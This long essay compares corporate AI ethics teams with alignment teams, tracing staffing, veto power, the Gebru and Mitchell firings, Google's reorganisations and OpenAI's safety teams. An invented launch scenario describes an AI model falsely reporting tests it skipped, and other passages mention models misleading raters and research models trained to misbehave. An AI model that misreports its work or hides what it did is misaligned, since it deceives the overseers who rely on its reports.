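Ethics staff gave engineers tools for comparing a model's performance across groups, but when some engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, often nobody could tell them. Engineers reasonably complained about this. A team will struggle to win the right to stop a launch if it can't say in advance what counts as failure.

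Ethics staff lack formal powers, so they rely on people they know, and frequent reorganisations break those connections. James had three bosses during a three-month internship. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their own company.

A few companies had a more formal system. Product teams filled in an impact assessment at the start of a project, and a sensitive use, such as advice on bail or sentencing, triggered a compulsory review by a committee. Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop where several groups went further and recommended giving everyone, from individual employees to board members, a veto that nobody could overrule. Few companies seem likely to agree to that.

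An alignment team can achieve more without a veto. If it invents a better training method, the colleagues who train the models may adopt it because it makes the models more useful. The team needs a veto in the rarer case where it concludes that a finished model is too dangerous to release. It then has to convince the same product managers of a prediction that is even harder to prove.

### Staff

An alignment team's main difficulty is getting enough machine-learning researchers. They could also build products for the company, so each one assigned to alignment means less product work. An ethics team also needs engineers, but it can recruit lawyers and sociologists whom no product team is trying to hire. It often has more trouble getting other people's time. Rakova's volunteers had trouble getting credit for their ethics work in performance reviews, and some risked their careers to investigate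 models that were about to be deployed.

The most recent count across companies comes from Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column of 18 March that also appeared in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The companies would not give Olson figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a business-intelligence firm in London, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of the companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373.

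OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, and again declined to give their own. Anthropic said that safety work was part of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function". That is plausible, and a search of public profiles will miss people. Even if the true total were twice the estimate, it would be under 7% of the staff.

The count is much less useful for comparing ethics teams with alignment teams, because Glass.ai put both kinds into one total. It included people who align models with human values, people who keep systems secure and people who work on a present harm, chatbots driving users into psychosis. It also included fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounty schemes, which pay people to report security flaws. It left out Microsoft, Meta and the rest of Google, where ethics teams have been more common.

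Other counts have different weaknesses. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, tried to measure the field in full-time jobs. Where only some staff at an organisation worked on AI safety, the author guessed the fraction and admitted that some guesses may have been too high. One reader objected that parts of the count included Google DeepMind but left out Anthropic and OpenAI.

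There seems to be no count of ethics teams across companies. These teams vary widely. A responsibility team at Google had about 90 people, while several of the 26 professionals interviewed at eight American companies for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) belonged to their employer's first attempt at full-time ethics work. Job titles would not help much with a count, because the same work may be called responsible AI, AI ethics or trust and safety.

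Headcount is also a poor measure of influence. According to Mint, one person was the main author of Anthropic's "constitution", the 84 pages of moral guidelines for its model Claude.

### Computing power and unreleased models

Computing power matters far more to an alignment team than to an ethics team. Alignment experiments mostly involve training models, often in several versions for comparison, and a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. The processors used could otherwise train the next product or serve paying customers, so OpenAI's 2023 promise to use 20% of its computing power for safety research was potentially very expensive.

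An ethics team can find many faults cheaply, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with a set of photographs. Repairs cost more, and the people Ali interviewed described shortages of money for new data, relabelling old data and staff to run a fairness test. If a repair requires retraining a large model, the ethics team needs the same processors as everyone else.

Alignment teams also need access to unreleased models more than ethics teams do. Anyone can test a released product, but researchers studying when and why a model starts to mislead its raters need versions saved during training and access to the model's internal workings. Companies that keep their models secret rarely give outsiders either.

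An ethics team's main problem is getting access early enough. Product teams often came to Ali's interviewees with a model that was already trained and close to release, when little could be changed. Consultations went better at the design stage. Several interviewees described cases where the right answer was not to use AI for a feature at all, which is nearly useless advice two weeks before a launch.

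### Freedom to publish

A team that cannot stop a launch can still embarrass the company into fixing a product. Rakova and colleagues found that disastrous press coverage was the most common reason organisations acted on responsible AI. Staff used the fear of such coverage in meetings, asking "What if ProPublica [an investigative news organisation] found out about ...?" Publication therefore matters more to an ethics team than to an alignment team. An ethics team's results also tend to concern products that customers are already using, which gives the company a reason to keep them private.

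Most AI companies publish little or no research on the ethical, social and legal sides of AI, as Nur Ahmed and colleagues found in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024). These companies may still do such work, since a firm with a busy ethics team and strict lawyers might publish nothing.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) measures how much research covers high-risk uses of AI systems after their release. Such work made up 4% of the corporate papers in its sample and 6% of the academic ones. Only six corporate papers dealt with effects on behaviour, and none with the risk that users become addicted to a chatbot or form a relationship with it. Universities did little better than companies, so company secrecy can't be the whole explanation, though academics who want to study these effects often need data that only the companies have.

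Alignment research can be awkward to publish as well. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) speculates that companies may dislike publicity for techniques that assume a model has intentions its maker does not want. It raises a similar concern about "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the fault, although Anthropic researchers pioneered this method. Even so, a company can more easily release a frightening result about an experimental model than an error rate for a product it sells.

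This also makes published papers an unreliable guide to a company's priorities. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares AI companies by the share of their publications devoted to safety, but that share depends on both what research the staff do and what the company lets them publish.

### The attention of the chief executive

Dave, another of Ali's interviewees, was told early in his AI ethics career that everything would change if he could get the chief executive to adopt one company-wide target for ethics or fairness. The advice makes sense for a team without a veto. Such a team has to complain through a chain of managers, many of whom have their own launches to protect, and only someone above them all can change what they are rewarded for.

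An alignment team needs the chief executive mainly for computing power, because a middle manager cannot allocate a large share of a company's processors. It may also get the chief executive's attention more easily than an ethics team does. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and nothing in either interview study suggests that ethics staff had a former colleague in such a position. A sympathetic chief executive still has to pay for processors and meet launch dates, so a budget helps the team more than sympathy does.

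Ethics teams probably need managers' attention more than alignment teams do, because it has to make up for their lack of a mandate. Several people told Rakova and colleagues that managers listened to their concerns because they were senior, so a junior colleague with the same evidence might have been ignored.

### The personal risk of objecting

When nobody at a company has the job of stopping a bad launch, anyone who tries to stop one takes a risk. Dave started the AI ethics work at his previous company and left because he expected to have to blow the whistle himself if a fault appeared near a launch. He had no protection, and ethics workers were often too junior for such decisions. Sam, who moved from a large technology company to a non-profit, also thought it was risky to call loudly for slowing down a product.

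Many of Ali's interviewees said the burden was heavier for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work and felt obliged to speak up. Some cited what happened to Timnit Gebru at Google as a warning. The study shows that fear of the consequences affects how these people work, but it did not compare careers, so it cannot show how much more often they suffer for objecting. Rakova and colleagues noticed signs of stress during their interviews, and some interviewees left their organisations within about a year, for reasons the researchers did not establish.

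Testimony from the alignment side is mostly about speaking in public. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that in 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about risks. Platformer also complained that the signatories gave few details, though such agreements would make details hard to give. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team until he resigned in February 2026, wrote in a farewell note that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our ...". These accounts come from people who chose to speak, usually at a moment of conflict, so they provide little evidence about an ordinary week on an alignment team.

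### An invented example: two faults and one engineering group

The company, people and numbers in this example are invented. A company plans to launch an AI assistant in two weeks. The assistant advises job-seekers on what salary to ask for and does programming work for business customers.

The ethics team gives the assistant pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name. In 5% of pairs, the assistant suggests a lower salary for the applicant whose name is common in a particular ethnic minority. The alignment team finds that in 2% of long programming tasks, the assistant claims to have run a test that it skipped. To fix either fault, engineers must collect new ratings and retrain the model. Only one engineering group is free, and each repair would take it the full two weeks.

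The company expects 100,000 job-seekers with such names and 250,000 long programming tasks in the first month. Each fault would therefore produce about 5,000 bad results (5% of 100,000 and 2% of 250,000), so comparing the totals does not settle the matter. The ethics team says that 5,000 people may ask for less pay than they could get. The alignment team is less interested in the number and worries that a model that has learned to hide skipped work may hide something worse when a later version runs with less supervision.

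In a company like those Ali and colleagues describe, the product manager decides what gets fixed. Her targets are the launch date and sales to businesses. Programmers will notice the missing tests and complain, but a job-seeker sees only one salary figure and has nothing to compare it with, so she tells the engineers to fix the false reports. The alignment team gets the repair it wanted, but its argument about later models played no part in her decision.

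Now suppose that a company lawyer warns her that the salary advice may break discrimination law, or that a journalist asks about it. She moves the engineers to fixing the salary advice. The ethics team's evidence hasn't changed, but ignoring it could now lead to a lawsuit or bad press.

She could also delay the launch by two weeks and fix both faults, or fix the false reports and release the assistant without salary advice. Both teams might prefer either option, but neither can insist on it. If the model had to pass a launch review before release, and both teams had to approve the result, she could no longer leave one fault in place to fix the other. She would have to drop the salary advice or ask her vice-president for another two weeks.

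## What happened at Google?

Google's Ethical AI team could advise product groups and publish research, but it did not decide what Google launched. In late 2020, its two leads, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, learned that they also lacked full control over what they published. Both had lost their jobs by February 2021. Google has since reorganised its responsible-AI staff several times. The latest change, which became public in August 2026, moves about 90 of them to the division that handles lobbying.

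### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In the autumn of 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and some of their colleagues were writing *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender. They argued that training ever larger language models uses a lot of energy, and that the climate damage falls hardest on communities that benefit least from the models. They also worried that models pick up prejudices their makers don't know about, because text from the internet over-represents some groups and contains plenty of prejudice, and nobody can check a collection of that size.

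"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also warned that readers easily mistake a language model's fluent sentences for the words of someone who means them. The model strings words together according to how likely they are to follow one another ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Gebru and her co-authors wanted developers to weigh these risks before training a model, and to select and document their data instead of gathering as much as possible. Fortune pointed out that Google had helped to develop some of the systems they criticised.

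Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, defended the decision in an email to staff. According to AI News (2021), he said Gebru had shared the paper only a day before its deadline, although internal review takes two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers' comments. He also said the paper ignored recent research on making large models more efficient and less biased.

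Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, replied publicly that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. His experience suggests that the objection about missing research was unusual for Google's internal review, though it doesn't prove that Google singled Gebru out. Academic reviewers often make that complaint, and the normal remedy is to add the missing references. The paper passed outside peer review and appeared at FAccT in March 2021.

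### How Gebru left

During the dispute, Gebru emailed an internal mailing list called Google Brain Women and Allies. "Stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference," she wrote in the message, which Platformer covered at the time. She described how managers had treated the paper and complained about slow progress in hiring women.

She had separately given her managers conditions for staying, including that they tell her who had reviewed the paper, and had offered to agree on a leaving date if they refused. Google replied that it accepted her resignation and would end her employment immediately. It said her email to the list reflected "behavior that is inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager", in words that Gebru posted on Twitter and Fortune (2020) reported on 3 December. (In January Kahn (2021) dated her exit to late November, when the dispute began.)

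Gebru says Google fired her, and Google insists she resigned. She had said she might leave, but at a later date and only if her managers refused her conditions. Google chose the date and cited her conduct as the reason, which is closer to a dismissal than a resignation. Why it dismissed her is much less clear, because the paper, the email about hiring and the conditions all reached her managers within days of one another, and only they know how much each influenced the decision.

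By the morning of 4 December, more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them Google employees, had signed an open letter supporting Gebru, according to Fortune (2020). They asked the company to strengthen its commitment to research integrity. Meredith Whittaker, who later dismissed catastrophic risk as a "ghost story", called Google's conduct retaliation. Deb Raji, who later wrote that AI safety research neglects institutions, said Gebru had taken the risk to protect the people she had hired.

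### Mitchell's dismissal and the new centre

In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of its computer network. She had reportedly been searching her own messages for evidence that the company had discriminated against Gebru. Google fired her on 19 February, saying an investigation had found that she breached its code of conduct and security policies. It accused her of removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data.

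Google's account and the reports about Mitchell's search could both be true, since someone collecting evidence that her employer mistreated a colleague may well copy files without permission. Her firing is therefore weaker evidence than Gebru's exit that Google punished people for their research. But the team had now lost both people who had built it, and other AI specialists had left in the meantime.

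The day before it fired Mitchell, Google had announced that Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering who worked on keeping Google's services running, would lead a new Responsible AI Research and Engineering Center of Expertise. She would report to Dean (Fortune, 2021), so the manager who had defended Google's treatment of Gebru would still oversee the work. In a video about her appointment, Croak said there was a lot of "dissension" among researchers and asked, "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?"

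Ethics researchers had long asked a similar question, but Gebru and Dean had disagreed about who decides whether a critical paper is published, not about how to define fairness. A new centre under the same senior manager did not change who made that decision.

Google planned to spend more on ethics research. In May 2021, three months after the company fired Mitchell, Croak told a Wall Street Journal event that her group would double to 200 researchers over the coming years. But new recruits would have known that the last people to argue with management over a paper no longer worked there.

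### What the firings meant to people worried about alignment

Few people on the alignment side seem to have written publicly about the firings. One who did was a Google employee, who published *Google's Ethical AI team and AI Safety* on LessWrong on the day Mitchell lost her job. *Google’s Ethical AI team and AI Safety* is not a defence of Gebru's research. The employee ranked the energy use of AI low among ethical priorities and valued the team's output about as much as most other work at Google. But the employee thought the firings were terrible news for alignment, for the following reasons:

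1. Organisations with the most computing power will be able to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. The employee put their lead at between one and a half and ten years.
2. Once small groups can afford to build AGI too, one of them will eventually build a dangerous system by accident. The employee thought there was a 50% chance of this within ten years.
3. Building an aligned AGI will take longer than building a careless one, by anything from two weeks to five years.
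4. When somebody finds a way to align AGI, a large organisation therefore has to adopt it before its lead runs out.

If a company has a three-year lead and alignment would add two years to the work, it has one year to decide whether to accept an alignment plan. An ethics team that managers trust might get the plan accepted in six months. If the plan's supporters instead have to persuade product managers one by one, and this takes two years, the company will decide too late.

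The employee had expected ethics teams to be a quick way to get alignment plans adopted. They already worked on changing AI systems for reasons other than performance, and some of their members might follow alignment research. The employee gave such a team at least an 80% chance of getting a plan adopted, if it had one and the standing to act on it, compared with about 30% for any other team. The team would need that standing because an aligned system would do worse on some measure that a middle manager cared about, and a manager can tell an engineer who asks for two more weeks that they must ship tomorrow or lose the job to a colleague.

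The firings undermined this hope in two ways. Gebru and Mitchell had tried to influence people outside their own team, and in the employee's view Google had retaliated against them for it. The employee had also assumed that companies keep ethics teams partly to protect their reputations, yet Google had put up with three months of bad press. The employee had even less faith that Amazon, Microsoft or Facebook would treat an ethics team well.

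The percentages are guesses, but the main argument does not depend on them. Anyone who wants a company to accept a slower or less capable product needs the authority to overrule the people whose targets would become harder to meet. Ali and colleagues later found that ethics staff at other companies had much the same difficulty in their work on fairness.

Some readers doubted that ethics teams could ever have played this part. A commenter who worked at Microsoft wrote that its leaders worried about AI that was biased or made mistakes, while people on LessWrong worried about AI that was too good at achieving the wrong objective. The commenter saw these concerns as almost opposites. The employee replied that "will make mistakes" was itself an alignment problem, and that failing to see this was perhaps the biggest fault of both fields. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* supports the employee's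 view, since it treats a speech recogniser that misunderstands accents as an alignment problem.

Another commenter argued that people who knew they were building AGI would hide it from any ethics panel, because outsiders would try to stop them or seize it. The commenter added that people who didn't know wouldn't ask for help, and might use a perfect alignment method to make users look at more advertisements. This is a serious objection to relying on an ethics team, but it applies equally to any internal group without the right to inspect every project.

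Somebody else cited the discussion of Mitchell's conduct and asked why the employee thought Google was in the wrong. The employee answered that the reasoning would hold even if both dismissals were completely justified. That goes too far. If Google fired Mitchell only because she took private data, her case is not evidence of what happens to people who press for safer products. The dismissals still support a weaker conclusion. Executives removed both leads of a respected team within three months and did not have to justify their reasons to anybody outside the company. An alignment team that relied on the same executives' goodwill would be just as exposed.

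The employee also wondered why hardly anyone else had discussed the subject, and concluded that people were afraid of saying anything that others would see as political. One commenter more or less confirmed this by calling the affair too messy to be worth the attention. A single post and its comments can't show what alignment researchers in general believed, but they suggest that some saw the firings as a dispute that didn't concern them, even though an alignment team would need the same protection.

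The employee listed legislation, trade union pressure and direct contact with the leaders of DeepMind or OpenAI among the remaining routes. Google later did something like the last of these when it put its alignment researchers inside the laboratory that builds its models.

### Faster reviews after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By January, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was trying to speed up the approval of AI products, according to a company presentation reviewed by The New York Times. Under an initiative called the "Green Lane", Google pushed its fairness and ethics review groups to approve AI projects more quickly. Development teams would find ways to carry out their own reviews, and Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take.

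Faster approval weakens a reviewer even if she keeps her formal powers, because she has less time to find faults and persuade anyone to fix them. Letting developers review their own work is also a problem, because any fault they find would delay their own launch.

Sam Altman of OpenAI tweeted that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". He called the news disappointing and promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful. He was badly placed to complain, because his own product had caused the rush. Demis Hassabis, whose laboratory belonged to Google's parent company, had recently told Time that many people working on AI "don't realize they're holding dangerous material". Pichai and Hassabis gave quite different impressions of how careful the company meant to be.

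In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the division that had housed the Ethical AI team, to form Google DeepMind. Dean became chief scientist. Google announced that Responsible AI would stay in Google Research, which would now report to James Manyika. The reorganization separated the researchers who studied the harms of large models from the division building the most important ones.

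### The end of the Responsible Innovation team

A separate group called Responsible Innovation, or RESIN, checked projects against the AI principles Google had set itself in 2018. Its founder, Jen Gennai, had helped to write them. The team conducted over 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the Bard chatbot, according to Sumability's *Google Restructures AI Ethics Team, Future Uncertain*, a summary of Wired's reporting. With about 30 staff, RESIN averaged roughly ten reviews a week, or seventeen a year per person. At that rate, it can't have examined most projects very deeply.

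In early 2024 Gennai suddenly left her post and Google divided her team. According to Wired's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, 90% of the staff went to trust and safety and the other 10%, which would be about three people, stayed where they were. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Google said the change put responsible innovation at the centre of its trust and safety efforts, but some employees did not know who would now review AI projects.

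Trust and safety is a bigger department with a permanent job, so the reviewers may have gained colleagues and resources. But it mostly deals with people who misuse finished products, while RESIN was meant to review products before release. When scammers are attacking a live service, the department can easily postpone reviewing a product that comes out in three months.

RESIN had moved into the global affairs division in 2022, and some staff had been uneasy about that too. About two years later it hardly existed as a separate team. This history is relevant to what happened in 2026, but it does not show that the move caused the break-up, since trust and safety was also part of global affairs.

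### Two kinds of team under one roof

In February 2024 Google DeepMind formed an organisation called AI Safety and Alignment, led by Anca Dragan, a computer scientist from the University of California, Berkeley. It combined existing groups with new ones, including a team working on AGI safety. It also took on present harms. Its first priorities included protecting children and stopping models from giving bad medical advice or amplifying bias.

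Two months later, Google decided to move its responsible-AI researchers from Google Research to DeepMind as well. SiliconANGLE's *Google announces huge company shakeup* (2024) dates the decision to 18 April. In Google's *Building for our AI future*, Pichai said the teams were moving "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He added that other responsibility teams had recently joined trust and safety, where Google was investing more in testing AI.

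Pichai's reason was good, because colleagues in the same laboratory are more likely to hear about a design while there is still time to change it. For the next two years, Google DeepMind had people working on present harms and people working on alignment, both close to the engineers training the Gemini models.

### The 2026 reorganisation

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would give up the day-to-day running of DeepMind to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, would take over and report to Pichai. Dean was leaving to found a company with a colleague. Fortune (2026) reported that staff in DeepMind's London office were shocked, and that some wondered whether Google was completing a shift of power to its headquarters in Mountain View, California.

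*The next chapter of our AI momentum* contains messages from Pichai and Hassabis, neither of which mentions the responsibility staff. Pichai told employees that the company had to "continue to move fast and with clear purpose". According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Kavukcuoglu said that DeepMind's mission to build AI responsibly would not change, but that his main focus was delivering the plans for Gemini, which called for "absolute intention and velocity".

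Three weeks later Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's AI Responsibility team, about 90 people, would move to global affairs. She had seen the internal email announcing the move, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). Google scheduled the transfer for early September as part of a wider reorganisation.

The team did two different jobs. It tested Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon. It also studied how people interact with chatbots and how the conversations affect them psychologically. The psychological research is about present harms, so an ethics team in the older sense might have done it. The weapons testing addresses catastrophic risk and resembles what OpenAI calls preparedness. Headlines about Google moving its "ethics"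 or "safety" team therefore each describe about half of the work. It is also unclear how many of the 90 had come from Google Research in 2024.

Several members told managers that the move would reduce their independence. They also expected to see less of the Gemini developers' work, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Testers who don't know what the developers are building may not know which questions to ask. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds that some feared they would miss cybersecurity threats in new models. Some staff were worried enough to request transfers to research groups staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

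Helen King, the DeepMind vice-president who leads the team, tried to reassure its members. She said the direction of their work would stay the same, they would keep their access to DeepMind, their computing power and their headcount, and publishing results outside the company would remain important. This account comes from *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian report based on one by Quartz. Google's explanation was that putting its responsibility teams closer together strengthened "their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

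Google moved responsibility staff closer to the models in 2024, then moved them again in 2026 to bring them closer to one another. Both aims are reasonable, but Google now has to explain how the team will keep what it gained from the 2024 move. King's promise of access is one answer, though being allowed to use a system gives the team less than sitting with the people who build it. A tester who can run every version of Gemini may still learn too late that the developers have decided to let it control a user's computer.

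There are arguments on both sides about the team's independence. Inside DeepMind, it would have worked under Kavukcuoglu, whose main task is to release Gemini models. Companies often separate inspectors from the department they inspect to avoid this kind of conflict. But Google put the team in global affairs, which tries to persuade governments to adopt rules that suit Google. Suppose the team finds that a model gives useful help with a toxin while lobbyists in the same division are telling a government that voluntary testing works well. The finding would be awkward for the division, and its managers can influence what happens to the finding.

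King's assurances cover resources and publication but not a right to delay a launch, and the accounts of the dispute do not suggest that the team had that right before. If it did not, it depended on developers listening to it, so losing contact with them matters more than it would to a team that could refuse to approve a launch.

### Which alignment groups stayed

The requests for transfers show that some research groups were staying in DeepMind. Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns* lists safety teams that cover model behaviour, privacy and security among them, but it is an anonymous and apparently machine-written summary, so it is weak evidence on its own. The AI Safety and Alignment organisation probably stayed, because "model behaviour" plausibly describes alignment work and the reports of the move do not list the organisation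 among the groups leaving. Google has not publicly confirmed this.

If the alignment organisation did stay, the split was probably between staff who assess models and staff who help to train them. It does not follow the line between present harms and catastrophic risk, because people who test for biological weapons left DeepMind along with people who study distressed chatbot users, while the alignment organisation, which also works on bias and child safety, remained. Even a manager who cared only about products would have little reason to move the staff who help with training to a lobbying division, because DeepMind uses their methods to make Gemini.

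### Resignations over military work

The conflicts that have become public since September are about military work instead. In October 2026 Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from DeepMind over contracts that let the Pentagon use Google's models in classified settings. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight of such uses was "not sufficient or meaningful enough", according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Liguori said her main reason for leaving was the company's growing involvement with the American and Israeli militaries.

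They also worried about how much control Google would have over a model after handing it over. Classified networks are cut off from outside systems, so the company can see little of how the military uses its models and has no clear power to stop a particular use. Google replied that it follows a consistent process for reviewing such contracts and that employees have safe ways to raise concerns. It has previously said its agreements contain conditions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Gennai's AI principles had ruled out weapons altogether, but Google dropped that promise in February 2025.

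Alex Turner, a research scientist who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, had already resigned in June. In April, about 600 employees had signed a petition against classified military work. Turner wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign a deal for such work, but the company did sign one. "At that point, I couldn't stay at Google in good conscience, so I left," he wrote in a post quoted in Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*.

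Turner's case is close to what the Google employee had feared in 2021. He was a safety researcher inside the laboratory that builds the models, and hundreds of colleagues made the same objection, but he still could not change the decision. That decision was about a customer, though, and safety researchers may have more influence over how DeepMind trains a model than over who buys it.

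## What happened at OpenAI?

OpenAI seems never to have had an ethics team like Google's. Staff who dealt with present harms worked in trust and safety or in research groups, while alignment had powerful supporters from the company's early years. Despite this support, OpenAI closed three teams concerned with advanced AI between 2024 and 2026 and reorganised a fourth. It also lost its head of ethics, reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist.

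### Where present harms fitted in

In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao describes three groups inside OpenAI. Intelligibberish (2026), a blog that retells parts of the book, lists them as Exploratory Research, which wanted more capable models; Safety, which wanted to prevent catastrophes; and Startup, which wanted to sell products as fast as possible. None of the three focused mainly on present harms.

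Many people in the Safety group were early followers of effective altruism. In the chapter *Gods and Demons*, Hao explains that the movement ranks problems partly by expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose a biased hiring program is certain to hurt 1 million people, while a runaway AI has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion. The second danger has an expected toll of 8 million deaths (0.001 × 8 billion), so it ranks higher, even though most likely nobody would die. The ranking depends on the 0.1% probability, which nobody can reliably measure.

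When OpenAI launched in 2015, Timnit Gebru had an objection similar to the distraction claim. She saw a group of mostly white men receiving huge sums to protect humanity from hypothetical harms, according to a summary on Pedro Doria's wiki of Hao's book.

But the Safety group did raise concerns about present harms. Its members opposed selling access to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, according to SuperSummary's study guide to *Empire of AI*. Their position gained some support when a product that the startup Latitude had built on GPT-3 later generated sexual material about children. They also feared that realistic pictures from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, would spread as deepfakes and help people manipulate elections. SuperSummary says that the Applied team, which made the commercial products, increasingly dismissed these worries.

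According to the blog Intelligibberish, OpenAI's trust and safety team had barely a dozen people when ChatGPT became popular in late 2022. ChatGPT soon had 100 million users, or roughly 8 million for each member of that team. The blog is a weak source, but even a team four times as large would have had about 2 million users per person.

Hao told Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*, that the two main factions drew opposite lessons from ChatGPT's success. The commercial side wanted to launch more products. People who feared extinction saw that some users were abusing the chatbot and concluded that they had been right to want to slow down. Such abuse was the trust and safety team's responsibility, so the group most worried about the distant future was using present harms as evidence for its view.

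None of these accounts describes a fight between trust and safety and the alignment researchers. Dave Willner, the head of trust and safety, and Todor Markov, an applied safety researcher, discussed GPT-4 together on a podcast, Integrity Institute's *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?* A friendly podcast is weak evidence of how the teams got along at work, but the two kinds of staff seem to have worked mostly on separate jobs, and their recorded quarrels were with people who wanted to launch products.

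### An early experiment with stated values

OpenAI also did research on present harms before ChatGPT. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, tried to change how GPT-3 answered questions on sensitive subjects. Their method was a loop:

1. Choose the subjects and write down how the model should respond to each.
2. Write questions and answers that follow those positions.
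3. Train the model further on these examples.
4. Test it, and write more examples where it still falls short.

About 80 examples were enough to improve the model's scores, including people's ratings of how well its answers matched the stated values. Larger versions of GPT-3 improved more. This was encouraging because it meant a small group could change a very large model's behaviour without collecting a huge dataset.

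The method requires someone to state the values openly, but other choices can still enter unnoticed through the instructions. Writers asked for "encyclopedic" answers had to keep them between 100 and 400 words and leave out personal stories and feelings. Someone asking about abuse might reasonably prefer a warmer reply.

### The founding of Anthropic

By the time Solaiman and Dennison published their results, OpenAI had lost much of its Safety group. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left in 2020 to found Anthropic. Hao calls this "The Divorce" and writes that Amodei and his co-founders took the danger that AI could devastate civilisation far more seriously than Sam Altman and the other executives did, and that Amodei had come to see Altman's conduct as a danger in itself.

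One dispute was over a "merge and assist" clause that Amodei wanted in OpenAI's charter. Under it, OpenAI would stop competing with a rival that was closer to building AGI safely and give it resources instead. According to Tech Brew, which describes Amodei's notes, this was his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. He then discovered that the deal let Microsoft block mergers, which would have made the clause useless. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, apparently a summary of a New Yorker investigation, adds that Altman denied the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud.

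Amodei now runs OpenAI's closest competitor, and his notes give only his side of the dispute. By his account, the split was over catastrophic risk and whether Altman could be trusted, and had nothing to do with how much OpenAI spent on bias or abuse.

The Safety group soon returned to its earlier size. Hao reports that funding for AI safety research linked to effective altruism exceeded $100 million a year in 2021 and 2022, up from an average of less than half that over the previous seven years. People on online forums urged others to take jobs at the labs that most needed watching, including OpenAI. She describes no similar movement to send ethics researchers there.

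These recruits joined a company that was selling products built on its safety research. Hao lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, code generation and scaling laws (rules for predicting how much a model improves with more data and computing power) among the projects that began as safety work and made OpenAI rich. Many of those worried about catastrophe felt that the company had turned their work against its purpose. An alignment team can therefore lose the argument about how fast to go even while the company relies heavily on its results.

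### The division of labour in 2023

Willner stepped down in July 2023. By December, OpenAI had given up looking for a successor and was replacing his division with three teams, according to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), a copy of a Verge item that cites The Information. Safety Systems would handle the safe release of models, including current ones. Preparedness would test for severe misuse, and Superalignment would work on controlling systems more intelligent than people.

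This looks like the clearest case of substitution at OpenAI. A division that dealt with present harms lost its leader, and two of the three teams that replaced it focused on disasters. But Safety Systems inherited the everyday problems, and we can't tell from the teams' names how many people or processors each one had. Superalignment, which had the biggest promise, soon turned out to be short of processors.

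### What became of the 20%

OpenAI had announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, the month Willner left. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike would lead it. They gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning a superintelligence, and OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

The words "by then" make the promise smaller than it sounds. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, Superalignment was due 20. If the company later had 400 units, those 20 would be 5% of the total. OpenAI also spoke of using this power over four years, so it could have started slowly without strictly breaking its promise.

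The team reportedly received between 1% and 2% of the computing power, often on the oldest hardware. That figure comes from *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, which does not make clear what total it is a share of. If it means everything OpenAI had at the time, the total would have had to grow tenfold for an original 20% share to shrink to 2%, and twentyfold for it to shrink to 1%. It is hard to believe that OpenAI's computing power grew that much in the ten months the team existed.

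Fortune (2024) had also reported that OpenAI failed to provide the computing power it had promised, so the shortage is much better established than its exact size.

### The end of Superalignment

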